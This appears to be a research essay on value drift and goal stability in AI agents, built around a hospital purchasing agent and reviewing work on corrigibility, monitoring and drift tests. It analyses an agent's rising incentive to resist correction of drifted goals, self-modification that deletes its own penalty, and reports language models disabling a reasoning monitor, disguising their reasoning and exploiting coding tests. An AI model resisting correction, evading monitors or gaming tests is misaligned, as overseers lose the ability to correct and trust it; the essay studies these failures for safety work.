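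The hospital's agent always satisfied these conditions. Its weight on quality lies between 0 and 1, a compact and convex set, and no nightly change exceeded the cap of 0.0005. If the same pressure continues, the weight will fall by 0.0005 a night until it reaches zero after 1,600 nights, and then stay there. This nightly update is a continuous function, and its only fixed point is a weight of zero on quality.

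Goertzel has the agent search for a fixed point instead of waiting to arrive at one. The agent divides the space of possible versions of itself into regions, tests a few versions from each, and then looks more closely wherever F seems to change a version least. Testing every version would take far too much computation, so a machine-learning model can guide the search. The method suits agents with enough resources to run many simulations of themselves. He argues that such an agent would also have a reason to keep itself simple enough to understand, because it could no longer guide its own changes if it became too complicated to predict.

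An agent that could predict itself would be better at finding a resting point, but the search does not favour resting points near the original goals. A weight of zero passes as well as any other. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), which cites the metagoal proposal, argues for a related limit on what a self-modifying agent can become. It warns that better validation results are not enough to establish real improvement unless the family of models the agent could reach stays bounded relative to the available data. This limit also leaves open which goals the agent ends up with.

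The search could also succeed while the goals keep changing forever. For example, the agent's weights on quality and delivery could be a point on a disc of radius 0.2, which is compact and convex. The point starts at the edge, where quality has a weight of 0.8, and moves one degree around the centre each night, a change of just under 0.0035. Over 360 nights the weight on quality falls to 0.4 and returns to 0.8, then the cycle repeats.

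If M is 360 nights, every interval contains the same 360 positions, so R(t+M) equals R(t). The agent is then in perfect equilibrium by Goertzel's definition, although its goals keep changing. The fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees is the centre of the disc, and the agent never gets closer to it. Goertzel may not mind, because under moderated evolution he hopes for something more like a "strange attractor", a pattern of endless change within limits. But then the equilibrium isn't evidence that the goals themselves are stable.

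### Anchoring the rule

To make goals return, the rule has to compare them with a reference, G_ref:

d(G(t+N), G_ref) ≤ c·d(G(t), G_ref).

Without pressure, an agent under a deviation penalty already follows this rule, with c equal to the retention factor. If c = 0.9 and the reference is 0.8, a weight of 0.3 must rise back above 0.75 within 22 nights. The reference is the only possible fixed point, because a weight at any other value must move closer to it each night.

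Here is how three of the rules apply to the changes that matter to the hospital.

| Rule | Weight falls by 0.0005 every night | One-night return from 0.3 to 0.8 | Deliberate change from 0.8 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking changes, c = 0.9 | forbidden | forbidden after a small change | forbidden once the weight has settled |
| Cap of 0.0005 a night | permitted | forbidden | permitted over 100 nights |
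| Anchored at 0.8, c = 0.9 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Lasting pressure still shifts the agent's goals under an anchored rule, as it does under a deviation penalty, but the rule limits how far they move from the known goals. The same pressure could move the goals any distance under the rule that changes must shrink.

The anchored rule removes the openness that Goertzel wants. He thinks an intelligent system has to balance preserving its identity with growing into forms that its earlier versions couldn't have understood. An agent already at its reference has a distance of zero, so the rule forbids any further change in its goals. The agent could still redesign its software and find better ways to buy drugs, but it couldn't adopt a weight of 0.85 unless someone changed the reference.

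Goertzel balances goal stability and moderated goal evolution with a hybrid metagoal. When the agent is achieving its ordinary goals tolerably well, it favours moderated evolution, but falls back on goal stability if it lacks the resources or certainty for that. If it does badly for a long time, it favours changing its goals, even where the conditions for keeping that change moderate don't fully hold. If survival or growth seems impossible under either rule, the agent may set both aside.

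This would help an agent that could not achieve its original goals, but it also gives an adversary or a careless manager a way to loosen the rules. If the finance office cut the budget until the agent could no longer afford good drugs, the agent would keep failing to buy them. The hybrid metagoal would then encourage it to care less about quality, when the pressure to do so was greatest.

In *Goals That Grow Back*, an essay from the opening of the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel describes his earlier metagoal as a rule that the agent's distance from its intended goals should keep shrinking. This is the anchored rule, which the formula in the 2024 paper doesn't express. He extends the idea to changes the agent doesn't choose, such as forgetting and damage. In his account, an agent fully possesses a goal if its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair would rebuild the goal after someone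 deleted the goal's written statement.

The essay also no longer requires each change to bring the agent closer to its intended goals, provided that repair between changes reduces the distance by more than the next change and any new damage add to it. Suppose each round of repair removes a tenth of the distance, and each round's change and damage add at most 0.01. If the distance starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.1, however many changes the agent makes. With seven rounds of repair between changes, each change can add about 0.05 under the same limit. Goertzel concludes that reconciling stability with openness then depends partly on how much time to leave between large changes.

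The distance no longer has a ceiling if repair can't keep up. If repair can remove at most 0.008 per round while changes and damage add 0.01, the distance grows by only 0.002 each round but reaches 0.5 after 250 rounds. Goertzel therefore wants the agent to compare the two amounts before every change, and to refuse a change while it is still recovering from earlier damage. He reports proofs in a longer technical paper, but the experiments have not yet been done.

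Repair preserves the agent's intended goals, but the essay allows these goals to change, as long as the agent doesn't change them by accident or without thought and supervision. They are therefore a reference that the agent can help revise. If the hospital's agent came to intend a weight of 0.7 after months of complaints, its repair processes would restore 0.7 after any damage and treat a return to 0.8 as damage.

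## Keeping the penalty in force when the agent can change itself

An agent that can revise its intended goals may also be able to revise the penalty that protects them. If the hospital's agent can edit its own code, it can change λ, β and v_ref, and the formula doesn't penalise those changes. Suppose the agent runs with β = 10, and steady complaints hold its weight on quality at 0.7. Its deviation penalty is (10/2)(0.1)², or 0.05. The agent could remove this penalty by restoring the weight to 0.8, but it could also do so by setting β to zero or changing v_ref from 0.8 to 0.7. Penalising edits to β would add another strength parameter, which the agent could also edit.

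### How an agent judges a change to itself

Whether the agent would make such an edit depends on how it judges one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can replace their own policy or utility function at any step. They compare three kinds:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to install a function that gives everything the highest score.
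- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. Changes to itself seem to make no difference, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would do.

In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent wouldn't, because its modified self would stop trying to win.

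In the hospital, a hedonistic agent would delete the deviation penalty, since lower totals are better and the formula's total is lower without the penalty. A realistic agent that judged by the whole of its present formula would keep the penalty, because it can foresee that its weight would otherwise keep falling, which would raise the total under that formula. If the complaints push the weight down with a strength of 1, and we ignore the rate penalty, the present formula gives −0.05 at a weight of 0.7 and 0.75 at a weight of 0.3.

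This protection works only if the agent itself uses the penalty when it judges changes to itself. If a separate program applies the penalty, and the agent judges those changes only by its weights on quality and price, then the penalty is another outside influence that could change what the agent buys, and the agent might have a reason to disable it.

### What goal preservation preserves

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists it among the aims that are useful for almost any final goal. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of the claim, showing that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function, at least in the situations it actually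 reaches.

The theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses. The hospital's drift came from retraining, which the agent didn't choose, and the same reasoning then protects the new values. At a weight of 0.8, the supplier of better drugs scores 8.2 and its cheaper rival 6.6. After a thousand nights the weight is 0.3, and the scores are 6.2 and 8.1. If the hospital now proposes to restore 0.8, the agent predicts that it would go back to the better drugs, which is a loss of 1.9 on every order under its present weights. It would be a gain of 1.6 under the original weights, but the agent no longer uses them. Applied from that night on, the theorem guarantees that the agent will keep acting optimally for a weight of 0.3.

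The further the agent drifts, the more reason it has to resist correction. When its weight w is below the switching point of 0.571, restoring the weight to 0.8 would make each order worse by 4 − 7w, judged by the agent's current values. This loss is 0.5 at a weight of 0.5 and 1.9 at 0.3. Above the switching point the loss is zero, because restoring the weight would not change what the agent buys.

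The agent has much less reason to prevent the drift than to resist its correction. None of the first 457 updates changes a choice, and the 458th loses the agent only 0.0005 per order, judged by the weight in force just before that update. An agent that looks further ahead would foresee losing 1.6 per order from night 458 on. But if it places one order a night and discounts the future by 1 per cent a night, on the first night it would value that entire loss at only about 1.6, the same as a single bad order. By the same calculation, an agent whose weight has already drifted to 0.3 would value avoiding the correction at 190. An agent's tendency to preserve its goals may therefore do little to prevent slow drift but a great deal to resist its reversal.

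Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent would also have a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

How strongly an agent resists also depends on what else it values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to a similar argument about self-preservation on the grounds that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. That argument therefore needs assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much each one counts, and so does the argument about goal preservation. If the purchasing agent also valued accepting a correction, it would let the hospital restore 0.8 as long as that value exceeded 190 at a weight of 0.3, or 50 at a weight of 0.5.

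### The timing problem

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has.

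A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, but not on the second, when she no longer has it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational about the means to her goals.

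A common reading of means-end rationality, the "wide-scope" reading, gives this some support. On this reading, a person is incoherent if they have an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and don't intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that such a person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or abandoning the belief. It adds that critics object to treating these options as equal, because abandoning the belief seems less rational than the other two.

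The critic replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping the goal is necessary for that. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the "delay objection". They answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving up the goal itself, because a failure caused by giving it up can't happen while she still has it. The critic responds that she is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary means, whether or not she has the goal when the failure happens.

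The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that cares about the state of the world, because whether the wall ends up blue doesn't depend on whether Marian still wants it to. Another participant in the discussion writes the agent's values at time t as V_t and the state of the world as s_t, and distinguishes an agent that maximises the expected sum of V_0(s_t) from one that maximises the expected sum of V_t(s_t). The first has a reason to keep its goal, while the second has a reason to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve, as the hedonistic agent does.

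Southan answers that his argument assumes neither sum and is not a prediction of what any agent will do. He accepts that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, such as how developers build them. The paper therefore gives a designer little reason to expect that an agent won't defend a weight of 0.3. An agent that felt free to drop that weight would also have no particular reason to return to 0.8.

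### Storing the reference outside the agent

One way to keep 0.8 available is to store it where the agent can't change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers this on a much larger scale, asking whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

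Storing the reference safely is the easy part. If an institution keeps several copies and trusts the majority, the chance of losing the original falls exponentially with the number of copies. Suppose each copy of the hospital's reference has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, and the hospital repairs damaged copies every year. The chance that a majority is corrupted in any one year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five.

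These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so Finnveden and colleagues recommend keeping copies far apart and replacing them one at a time. Distance wouldn't protect the copies if the agent, or a finance director, had permission to edit them all.

Error correction also can't prevent drift that comes from processing data correctly. The hospital's computers carried out all thousand updates without a fault. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest frequently resetting AI systems to a well-tested earlier state. If the hospital restored the original agent every 100 nights, the weight would never fall below 0.75, even with no deviation penalty. Restoring it at least once every 457 nights would be enough to prevent the switch to cheaper drugs.

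But a reset also erases what the agent has learned, including any lesson about degraded drugs. For work that needs long experience, Finnveden and colleagues propose supervision by copies that have seen less and can block catastrophic actions. When a decision is important or unclear, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original system and give it only the information it needs. The institution can also ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. A majority vote would remove random drift, but if all the systems had received the same complaints from the finance office, they would probably have drifted the same way.

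Even an undamaged reference can become hard to apply. Suppose "quality" originally meant the share of tablets that pass a laboratory test. If the hospital starts buying treatments made for individual patients, there may be no batch to test, and the stored 0.8 no longer determines what to buy. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this kind of problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent finds that its goal was specified in terms that don't fit the real world. They list it as an open problem.

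Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal in a mind instead of a text. An AI system could discuss many difficult cases with the institution's founders, and the institution could later start it up from scratch as a judge. To judge a new treatment, though, it would first have to learn about it, and what it learned might change its values. They give three signs that this has happened:

- The informed judge clearly contradicts values that the original stated without ambiguity.
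- A less informed copy, given a short but faithful summary of the informed judge's reasoning, is confident that the judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- Copies reach different verdicts when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

A good decision can sound terrible in a short summary, so the less informed copy should object only when it has strong proof. If the copies can't agree, the institution can choose a safe option that isn't the best, or keep its systems away from the subject. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. For a hospital, that would mean refusing every new treatment, which would keep 0.8 easy to interpret but harm patients.

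Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Their argument is about what would be feasible with enough time and investment, and it assumes that people can already give AI systems the intended goals. They also warn that repeatedly resetting a mind could be seriously wrong if AI systems matter morally.

### An agent that accepts correction

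A stored reference is of little use if the agent stops people from restoring it. An agent is *corrigible* if it is willing to let people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025; ICML 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible version.

In Hudson's example, an agent in a gridworld has to reach a target. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. An agent that can refuse requests goes straight to the target and refuses any it receives. If the designer bans refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards the agent for accepting requests, it may trigger them on purpose.

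Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse for free, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests, and then to pay it as if it had refused. If Q(a, refuse) is the total reward the original goal would expect from action a with updates refused, the new reward for choosing a is

Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it doesn't,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent is also *myopic*, which means that it maximises only the reward for its present choice and gives no weight to later rewards.

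Suppose the target is worth 1 and loses 10 per cent of its value with each step. The direct route takes five steps and the detour takes seven. The tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and δ is 0.01.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Direct route, accept | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Press the button, refuse | 0.48 | 0.48 |
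| Press the button, accept | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The agent's best plan is now to take the direct route and shut down if asked. It earns the bonus whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. The agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, because it receives its reward when it chooses an action, before the action can change anything. An extended version discourages the agent from creating other agents that resist correction, but the designer must know which actions would create them. Preventing updates must also reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, or the agent will be indifferent to whether it prevents them.

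In a gridworld test of shutdown, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit and could receive an update that stopped them from picking unripe fruit. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour. Large rewards for accepting updates did about as well overall, but often led agents to ignore ripe fruit and seek out an update.

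Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent when the prompt gave them the transformed goal, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated 92 per cent of the time. The prompt made them accept oversight but did not improve their aims. Hudson has not yet tested language models trained on the transformed goal.

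The transformation therefore stops the agent from resisting having its earlier values restored, but doesn't restore them. If the purchasing agent had drifted to 0.3, it would let the hospital restore 0.8. At 0.8, it would just as readily let the finance office install 0.3, if that office had access to the update channel. Hudson warns that someone could use such a channel to make an AI system serve narrow private interests.

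The agent's corrigibility could drift too. If training lowered the bonus δ by 0.0005 a night from 0.01, the agent would begin to refuse updates after 20 nights. A larger bonus would give more protection without changing which route the agent prefers. But the agent must also stay myopic. If it came to discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, accepting certain shutdown would earn δ now and lose at least δγ/(1 − γ) in later bonuses, provided its other rewards weren't negative. Once γ passed one half, the agent would do better to refuse, however large the bonus.

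### An agent that repairs its own corrigibility

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility might partly maintain itself. He describes a broad "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which an agent would move towards acceptable behaviour. An agent that mostly wants to help people oversee it has a reason to tell them about its remaining faults and help fix them. A purchasing agent that gives slightly the wrong weight to quality has no such reason, since the weight is right by its own standards. If Christiano is right, designers need only get an agent's corrigibility roughly right at the start.

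A simple model shows what keeping the penalty in force requires. Let e measure how far the agent falls short of full corrigibility, where 0 means it is fully corrigible and 1 means it never cooperates with correction. In each round, training and other pressures add u to e, and repair removes re(1 − e), for some constant r. Repair is slow when e is near 0, because there is little to fix, and when e is near 1, because the agent no longer wants to fix the shortfall.

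With r = 0.4 and u = 0.05, an agent that starts with e below 0.85 settles at about 0.15. Above 0.85, damage outpaces repair and e grows to 1. If u rises to 0.09, the edge of the basin falls from 0.85 to 0.66 and the resting point rises from 0.15 to 0.34. If u exceeds r/4, which is 0.1 here, the basin disappears and e grows to 1 for every agent. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect r to be above zero, but it doesn't show that r is large enough for the basin to exist.

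Goal preservation is one possible source of u. Demski and Garrabrant list corrigibility as an open problem partly because agents have an instrumental incentive to resist modification. The purchasing agent's incentive grows as its weight drifts, so a basin that was wide enough on the first night might be too narrow by the thousandth.

Another objection is that the agent can repair only the faults it recognises. After years of complaints, it might come to believe that it should answer to the finance office. It would then report its faults to that office, accept corrections from its staff and find nothing wrong with its own corrigibility. Even if the agent remained loyal to the right people, they would still have to notice that the weight was 0.3 and know that it should be 0.8.

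### What each method needs to keep fixed

| Method | What starts the return | What the agent returns to | What must not drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| External copy | a schedule or a review | the stored values, as the judges interpret them | the copies, access to them and the judges |
| Corrigibility transformation | an update from the overseers | whatever the overseers send | the acceptance bonus, the agent's myopia, control of the update channel and the overseers' own standard |
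| Self-repair | the agent noticing a fault | cooperation with its overseers | the agent's idea of who its overseers are, and its ability to repair faults faster than they arise |

Only the external copy contains the original values, but the agent may resist having them restored. The transformation removes that resistance, so the two methods work well together. Self-repair could help keep the agent cooperative between restorations, but it is the hardest of the three methods to check from outside because it depends on the agent's own view of its faults.

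The transformation fits less well with an agent that applies the deviation penalty to itself. Hudson's proof covers only goals that place no value on which goals the agent has, and a deviation penalty does place value on them. To stay within the proof, the hospital would have to leave the penalty out of the agent's own goal and have a trainer apply it from outside. The agent would accept the resulting updates, but it would no longer have its own reason to protect β or the reference, so the trainer would have to protect them.

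## Testing whether an agent returns after drift

A trainer who protects β and the reference still needs to check that the penalty works. A year of steady values is weak evidence that it does, because the agent may have faced no pressure to change. A release test checks this directly. The tester pushes the agent's values away from the original, stops pushing, and measures how the values then move.

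### Pushing the values and letting go

For the hospital's purchasing agent, the test could go like this:

1. Store the original agent and estimate its weight on quality several times from a fixed set of test orders, to learn how much the estimates vary.
2. Make two copies. Train one on feedback with a known excess of finance complaints, and give the other the same number of updates without the excess.
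3. Continue until the first copy's displacement stops growing. The difference between the two copies is then the offset.
4. Remove the excess complaints, but keep updating both copies with the penalty in force.
5. Keep measuring both copies against the original until the displacement stops shrinking, and work out the half-life.

The updates have to continue after the release because a penalty in the training objective has no effect on frozen weights. The second copy shows how far ordinary feedback moves the values, so the engineer doesn't count that movement as part of the offset.

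Reaching 94 per cent of the offset takes four half-lives, or 556 updates for an agent with a λ of 2,000 and a β of 10. The engineer doesn't have to wait 556 nights, since she can run the updates on the copies one after another.

Two measurements give a rough half-life. If the displacement is x_0 at the release and x_n after n updates, the half-life is

n ln 2 / ln(x_0/x_n).

Displacements of 0.10 and 0.06, measured 100 updates apart, give 136 updates. But if the second measurement is wrong by 0.01, the answer could be anything from 100 to 194. It is safer to take many measurements and fit a curve to them, and the curve should allow for some displacement that never goes away:

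x_n = r + (x_0 − r)ρⁿ,

where r is the part that remains. Suppose an agent has λ = 9 and β = 1, and its reference follows it at a rate of η = 0.01. After twenty steps under a pressure of 1, its displacement is 0.93, and ten steps after the release it is 0.41. A tester who stopped there would report a half-life of about nine steps and expect a full return. In fact the displacement levels off at 0.18. Measured against its own moving reference, this agent returns completely, so the tester has to use the stored original.

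The tester should apply pressure at several strengths and in both directions, because an agent may return from a small displacement but not from a large one, as happened with the hospital's agent when the finance office tripled its pressure. Under a squared penalty, doubling the pressure doubles the offset, so an offset that more than doubles is a warning that drift is creating further pressure.

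Some researchers reduce the whole path to a single number. *SPASM* (2026) questions a simulated persona before a conversation begins, measures how far its later answers move from those first ones, and takes the area under the resulting curve. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gives agents a mood variable and measures the area between its path down and its path back up. The area is zero for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 for one with simple persistence, and 21.19 for one whose mood has strong momentum. An area is convenient for ranking agents, but it combines how far an agent was displaced with how slowly it returns, and a designer would fix those in different ways. In the formula used here, the displacements after a release add up to x_0/(1 − ρ). The total is 8.8 both for an agent that starts at 0.88 and retains 0.9 of its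 displacement at each step and for one that starts at 0.44 and retains 0.95.

### Finding slow drift

Release tests cannot cover every pressure an agent will meet, so the agent also needs monitoring in use. Comparing each version with the previous one is a poor way to do this, and measurement noise makes the comparison less reliable.

Suppose an agent's values move by 0.01 between checks, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two consecutive measurements then has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.14. If an engineer raises an alarm whenever this difference exceeds three standard deviations, she gets an alarm in 0.27 per cent of checks when nothing is drifting and in 0.28 per cent with the drift. After 100 checks the values have moved by 1, which is ten times the standard deviation of a single measurement, but comparing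 consecutive measurements still gives her no useful evidence of the drift.

Comparing each measurement with the original values works much better. If she knows those values accurately and raises an alarm when the measured displacement exceeds 0.3, she has a 50% chance of catching this drift by the 19th check.

She can do better again by letting small excesses accumulate. Quality-control engineers use a cumulative-sum chart for this, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If x_n is the displacement measured at check n, the chart tracks

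S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + x_n − k),

and raises an alarm when S_n passes a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero when the measurements contain only noise. For a noise of 0.1, common choices are k = 0.05 and h = 0.5. Ignoring the noise, these settings catch a drift of 0.01 per check at the 15th check. (This version catches drift in one direction, and a second chart with the signs reversed covers the other.)

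The chart's advantage is greater when the displacement is small and constant. If the values have settled 0.1 from the original, the chart takes about 10 checks on average to raise an alarm, while the fixed limit of 0.3 takes about 44. The chart also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 930 checks instead of one every 740.

Suppose the hospital's engineer can estimate the weight on quality with an error of 0.01, which is twenty times the nightly update of 0.0005. A chart with k = 0.005 and h = 0.05 would raise the alarm on about the 24th night, when the weight was 0.788 and the agent was 434 nights away from switching suppliers.

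The chart can't distinguish drift from an approved change, so whenever the hospital adopts a new reference, the engineer has to restart the chart from it. The chart also assumes that measurement errors are independent. If someone rewrites the test orders and the new ones give slightly lower estimates every time, the errors add up just as drift does.

### Inferring a return from ordinary fluctuations

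*Drift No More?* tries to detect a pull towards a resting point without releasing the agent from anything. In one of its tasks, language models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. At each turn the researchers computed the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1 after the same conversation. The lines they fitted have the form

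ΔD = a + bD,

where D is the divergence at one turn and ΔD is its change by the next. The table gives the resting point and the retention factor that each line implies.

| Model | Reminders of the goal | a | b | Resting point, −a/b | Implied retention, 1 + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 1.74 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 0.74 | −1.25 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | 15.51 | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
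| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | 15.82 | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | 29.20 | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | 42.93 | −2.44 | 17.6 | −1.44 |

The researchers treat a negative b as the sign of a restoring force, but it has two more mundane explanations. One is independent noise, which gives a slope b of exactly −1 because the expected next value is the same whatever the present value is. Four of the six slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25. Independent noise could also account for the paper's strong rank correlations.

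The other explanation is a random walk, which has no resting point. Its true slope is zero, but the slope fitted to a short stretch is usually negative because the fit compares each value with the average of that same stretch. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out the size of this bias in the 1970s. With 25 changes, about 95 per cent of random walks give a negative slope. The usual t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, therefore has to be below about −3.0 to make a random walk unlikely. With seven changes, the threshold is about −3.4.

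Eight turns contain only seven changes, and the rank correlations in the paper are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if each line were fitted to seven points. Assuming seven points, the reported fits give t-statistics between −1.4 and −3.6, and only LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders passes. The researchers report that b stayed negative when they resampled the conversations, but every short series has the bias, so resampling doesn't remove it.

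The retention factor of −1.44 in the bottom row of the table means that the divergence jumps to the other side of the resting point at each turn and lands 44 per cent further away. Taken literally, this means the divergence never settles, but the paper's example of a resting point that fell under reminders depends on this row. For the 70B model, the estimated resting point rose under reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

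The resting points of the two LLaMA models are also far from zero, and probably couldn't have been close to it, because the reference was GPT-4.1, a different model. A LLaMA model that hadn't drifted at all since the first turn would still differ from GPT-4.1 on the last. A test of drift should compare each LLaMA model with the same model given the original instructions in a fresh conversation.

The data do show that the divergence didn't grow uncontrollably over eight turns. In a second task, where models played customers of an airline or a shop, reminders lowered the average divergence by between 6 and 12 per cent and improved the scores from a judging model. Reminders are therefore useful for correcting a model during a conversation. But a reminder restates the goal, which itself pushes the model towards the reference. A release test measures whether the model recovers when the contrary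 pressure stops and nobody repeats the goal.

### Drift in the context and drift in the weights

The experiment closest to a release test concerns facts instead of values. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) asked seven open-weight models 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two collections. Each model first answered in a clean conversation. In a second conversation, the user insisted more and more strongly on a particular wrong answer, then asked the model to ignore all that and answer from factual knowledge. The measure is the probability of that wrong answer minus its probability in the clean conversation, so zero means a full return.

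Many models stayed displaced after the reset. Mistral-7B had a gap of 0.25 on one collection and 0.66 on the other. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a small gap on the first collection but a gap of 0.27 on the second, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

Shnaidman then tried other ways to restore the original behaviour, and judged them by a strict standard that included a gap of at most 0.025. Having the user admit the mistake, adding a system instruction and asking the model to check itself each met the standard in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and collection. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary met it in 11, and deleting the conversation met it in all 14. Supplying trusted evidence raised accuracy from 37 to 93 per cent, even with the whole conversation still in place.

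Although the user had stopped insisting, the earlier messages were still in the model's context and could influence every later answer. In the formula, this counts as continued pressure, so the remaining gap is more like an offset than a failure to return.

The complete recovery after deletion needs the same care. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so starting a new one gives the original behaviour without any restoring force. Retraining does change the weights, so a new conversation then starts with the drifted values, and only further updates or a stored copy can bring back the original values. An agent that keeps notes between conversations is an intermediate case, because deleting a conversation leaves the notes. A tester should therefore record whether the context, the notes or the weights changed.

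In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how to measure an agent during a long session without disturbing the session. They collected 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then deleted the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant.

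The measured drift was already present in the first tenth of a session and declined slightly afterwards. Automatically shortening the history had an average effect of only −0.03 across 169 cases. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model close to the top score, including models that had hardly drifted, so the high scores alone don't show a return to the original behaviour. On other tasks with a strict output format, the reminder improved compliance no more than a similar message that didn't mention the persona. Ding and colleagues conclude that it resets a model's manner in general rather than specifically reversing drift. Anyone who uses a reminder to restore an agent should check that the agent returns to its original behaviour without overshooting.

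The scores also depended on the judge. Five judging models that scored the same material disagreed about the direction of the average drift, although they agreed more about which models drifted more. A tester who changes judges halfway through could easily mistake the change for drift or recovery. The scores also describe how a model talks, and an expressed liking for Python is weak evidence of what it would do with a hospital's budget. Testers could question a copy equally well by giving it choices between suppliers.

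Whether a change counts as drift or return can depend on the reference. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models gradually stop behaving as a user asked and go back to their default, which is drift from the assigned behaviour but a return to the model that left training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar account, in which models that talk without a human partner settle into the character that training reinforced most. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a model's activations to track its persona. Conversations about philosophy and therapy often moved away from the assistant persona, while some writing conversations began away from it and moved back. Nobody applied or removed a known pressure in those conversations, so we can't tell from them what caused the movement back.

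### Agents that pursue another goal for a while

A different kind of experiment gives an agent a goal, has it pursue another for a time, and checks whether it returns to the first. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The researchers gave the agent the lasting goal of minimising emissions, but told it to maximise profit first, as a means to that goal. When the fund reached its target, after 2 to 64 steps, at least 95 per cent of its holdings were in profitable, high-emission companies. The agent then had ten steps to return to cutting emissions.

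They scored the agent's purchases and its remaining holdings separately. Both scores compare the run with another in which the same model pursued the lasting goal from the start. A score of 0 means no more drift than in that run, and 1 is the maximum.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Its holdings drifted noticeably only in the hardest version, where 64 steps of profit-seeking came first and messages then urged it to continue; the score there was 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

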